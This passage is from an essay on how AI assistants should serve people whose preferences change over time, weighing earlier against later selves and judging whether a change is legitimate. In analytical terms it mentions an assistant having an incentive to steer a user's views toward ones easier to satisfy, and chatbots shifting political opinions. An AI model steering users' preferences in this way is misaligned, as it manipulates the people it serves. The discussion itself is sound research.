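The calculation compares the two selves' scores. Noisy answers shrink these scores, so a self that gives them has less influence. If the later Ana had answered carelessly because she was tired, and her difference came out at 0.6, the earlier Ana would win with any weight above 0.43. Carroll and colleagues add that if people reconsider the weights at every decision, even reasonable weights can lead to plans that they keep abandoning. And if future selves count, a system that can create them can also change the result by doing so.

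An AI system could combine the preferences of a person's earlier and later selves by multiplying their satisfaction scores instead of adding them. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, use this method for an assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes, treating each friend at each checkpoint as a separate individual. A plan that gives the earlier self 9 and the later self 1 beats one that gives them 5 and 4 if we add the scores (10 to 9), but loses if we multiply them (9 to 20). Multiplying protects every self from near-total neglect, even one whose preferences should be neglected.

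Another approach is to serve the preferences a person would have under ideal conditions, rather than those they actually have at any point in their life. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004) is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish to be. Yudkowsky proposed it for humanity as a whole, but the idea also applies to one person. It works well when preferences rest on misinformation. If Bob believes in a conspiracy only because someone forged the evidence, what he would want if he knew about the forgery is a better guide than what he wants now.

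But nobody can observe the ideal Bob, and describing him requires judgements that can't be derived from his actual preferences. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Full-Stack Alignment* about "laundered" preferences, from which analysts have removed supposed errors. Deciding what counts as full information or a distorting condition requires a view of how people should think and live. Even a fully informed Ana might reach different conclusions about how much a chicken's suffering matters depending on which arguments she heard first, so there may be no single ideal Ana to consult.

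### Whether real values change at all

Some people would reject the whole problem. They think a person's terminal values (things wanted for their own sake) don't change and shouldn't, and that only instrumental values (things wanted as a means to something else) change. On this view, someone's opinions about how to organise society should develop over the years, so those opinions were never terminal. A system should serve the person's deeper, fixed value about how such opinions should develop.

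This view accounts for people's preferences about how they themselves change, which the eight objectives leave out. Alice's first instruction expressed such a preference. But the view's defenders concede that real people confuse terminal with instrumental values and that their values drift. The view also has the same weakness as the economists' claim that tastes never change, since one can always explain a change by supposing a deeper value that stayed the same. Even if everyone has such deeper values, an assistant would have to work out which changes they permit. If Alice's deepest value is to live by her own considered judgement, the assistant still needs to know whether her request for fast food reflects that judgement.

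### Judging how the change came about

Several researchers would therefore judge how a person's preferences change instead of choosing which of their selves to serve. Nora Ammann, whose work Carroll and colleagues cite, proposes that a change is more legitimate the more the person determined it themselves. Someone who takes up music in order to learn to love it has directed the change, but someone an app has slowly trained to crave short videos has not. On this account, a system can do wrong by causing illegitimate changes or by preventing legitimate ones. An assistant that suggests hobbies only from a person's existing tastes could prevent legitimate changes without persuading anyone of anything.

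The weak point of this test is the idea of self-determination. Everyone's values come partly from parents, teachers and friends they did not choose, so the test can't require freedom from influence. It has to separate good influence from bad, and people disagree about which is which for much the same reasons that they disagree about values. Some observers would call a religious upbringing guidance, for example, while others would call it indoctrination.

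Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should aim to follow the standards that suit its social role, rather than preferences, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. On this view, a general assistant should do what a good assistant would do. This gives a sensible answer for Alice. A good human assistant would probably remind her of what she had asked, check that she meant it and then order the food, without needing a theory of which was the real Alice.

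However, short rules such as "respect her autonomy" can support either answer, since Alice gave both instructions. The people who negotiate the standards also have preferences that change, and AI systems may influence those too, so the question of which preferences to serve applies to them as well. A society can also agree on bad standards. Edelman and colleagues complain that a preference model would record the rejection of slavery as an arbitrary shift, with no way to show that it was progress. But rules for a good assistant written in a slaveholding society, by the people whom that society consulted, might have been no better than such a model.

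Their own proposal is to record people's reasons and how their values support one another, so that a system can tell a reconsidered value from a passing taste or an addiction. This record would help with Ana, whose votes alone don't show why she changed. But people can give elaborate reasons for bad views, and deciding which reasons count as real reconsideration is again a moral judgement.

### Requiring later approval

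A third proposal is to ask the person afterwards. According to Carroll and colleagues, Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggested in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Diana would approve of her nudge once energised, but Bob would also approve of his once converted. Pettigrew therefore proposed requiring approval both before and after the nudge, which protects Bob but rules out nudging Diana. ParetoUD extends this stricter test to whole sequences of actions.

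In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran make later approval one of five constraints on a system that tries to improve a person's well-being. At the end of the period, the person's dissatisfaction with how things went must not exceed a set limit. The system must avoid stirring up conflict between the person's short-term wants and their deeper commitments. It must not change their preferences too far or too fast compared with a baseline, or make their factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

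The other constraints fix some of the problems with relying on later approval. Bob's approval after his conversion would not be enough if the conversion was sudden or rested on false claims. But a slow conversion that used only true, carefully selected stories could satisfy every constraint if the limits were loose. Tight limits would also block good changes, because the limit on influence measures how far someone has moved, not whether the change is for the better. An assistant that helped a bigot overcome his prejudice would use up as much of its permitted influence as one that made him more prejudiced. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that deciding which changes are improvements requires further moral commitments, and they say that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence.

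### A change of mind about politics

In Alice's case, most people agree that health is good and that cravings pass, but there is often no such agreement about political changes. Suppose Ana, who now backs the animal welfare rules, sets up a monthly donation to a campaign for them and tells her assistant to refuse if she ever asks to cancel it. She then moves to a village where several of her new friends keep poultry. Two years later, she asks the assistant to cancel the donation and give the money to a farmers' group.

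Under initial reward, the assistant refuses Ana's request. Under real-time or final reward, it complies, but it would also have had an incentive to steer her towards whichever view was easier to satisfy, and experiments have shown that chatbots can shift political opinions. A rule that every self must agree compares each action with doing nothing. Here that favours whichever of Ana's selves acted first, because the campaign keeps receiving the money if the assistant does nothing.

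Deciding whether the change was legitimate also involves a political judgment. A campaigner might say that Ana has absorbed the outlook of people who profit from cheap chicken, while a farmer might say that she has finally met the people who would pay for the rules, and both could be right. Her earlier view may also have come from her friends at the time, so an observer who discounts only her later view because other people influenced it is taking a side.

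An observer can check for this bias by imagining the same history in reverse. Suppose two years among campaigners had turned Ana from a supporter of the farmers into an opponent. If the observer would call that an education but calls the actual change corruption, they are judging her conclusion rather than how she reached it. The answers to some questions don't depend on which side she ended up on, such as whether anyone lied to her or hid the other side's case, whether she could have disagreed without losing her friends, and whether she has heard the best objections to her new view. An assistant could ask her these questions and offer her the objections without deciding who is right about chickens.

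A drawback of the reversal test is that it would treat a change from accepting slavery to rejecting it exactly like the opposite change, provided that the two came about in the same way. Most people believe that rejecting slavery was progress because of the conclusion people reached, and a system that never judges conclusions can't count it as progress for that reason. A system that does judge conclusions needs a way to tell settled moral questions from open ones, and people disagree about which are settled. Some animal advocates think that future generations will regard factory farming much as we regard slavery, while other people think the comparison is absurd.

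For Ana's donation, the assistant doesn't have to draw that line. The money is hers and she can restart the payments at any time, so a mistake would do little harm. The assistant could remind her of her earlier instruction, ask what has changed and wait a week before acting. For Alice, waiting until after dinner might be enough. Waiting helps because cravings and moods usually pass, while considered revisions more often last, whichever way someone's opinion has moved. But it also keeps the old instruction in force, and a year's wait would in practice favour the campaign. The delay should therefore be short, and Ana should choose its length when she gives the instruction.
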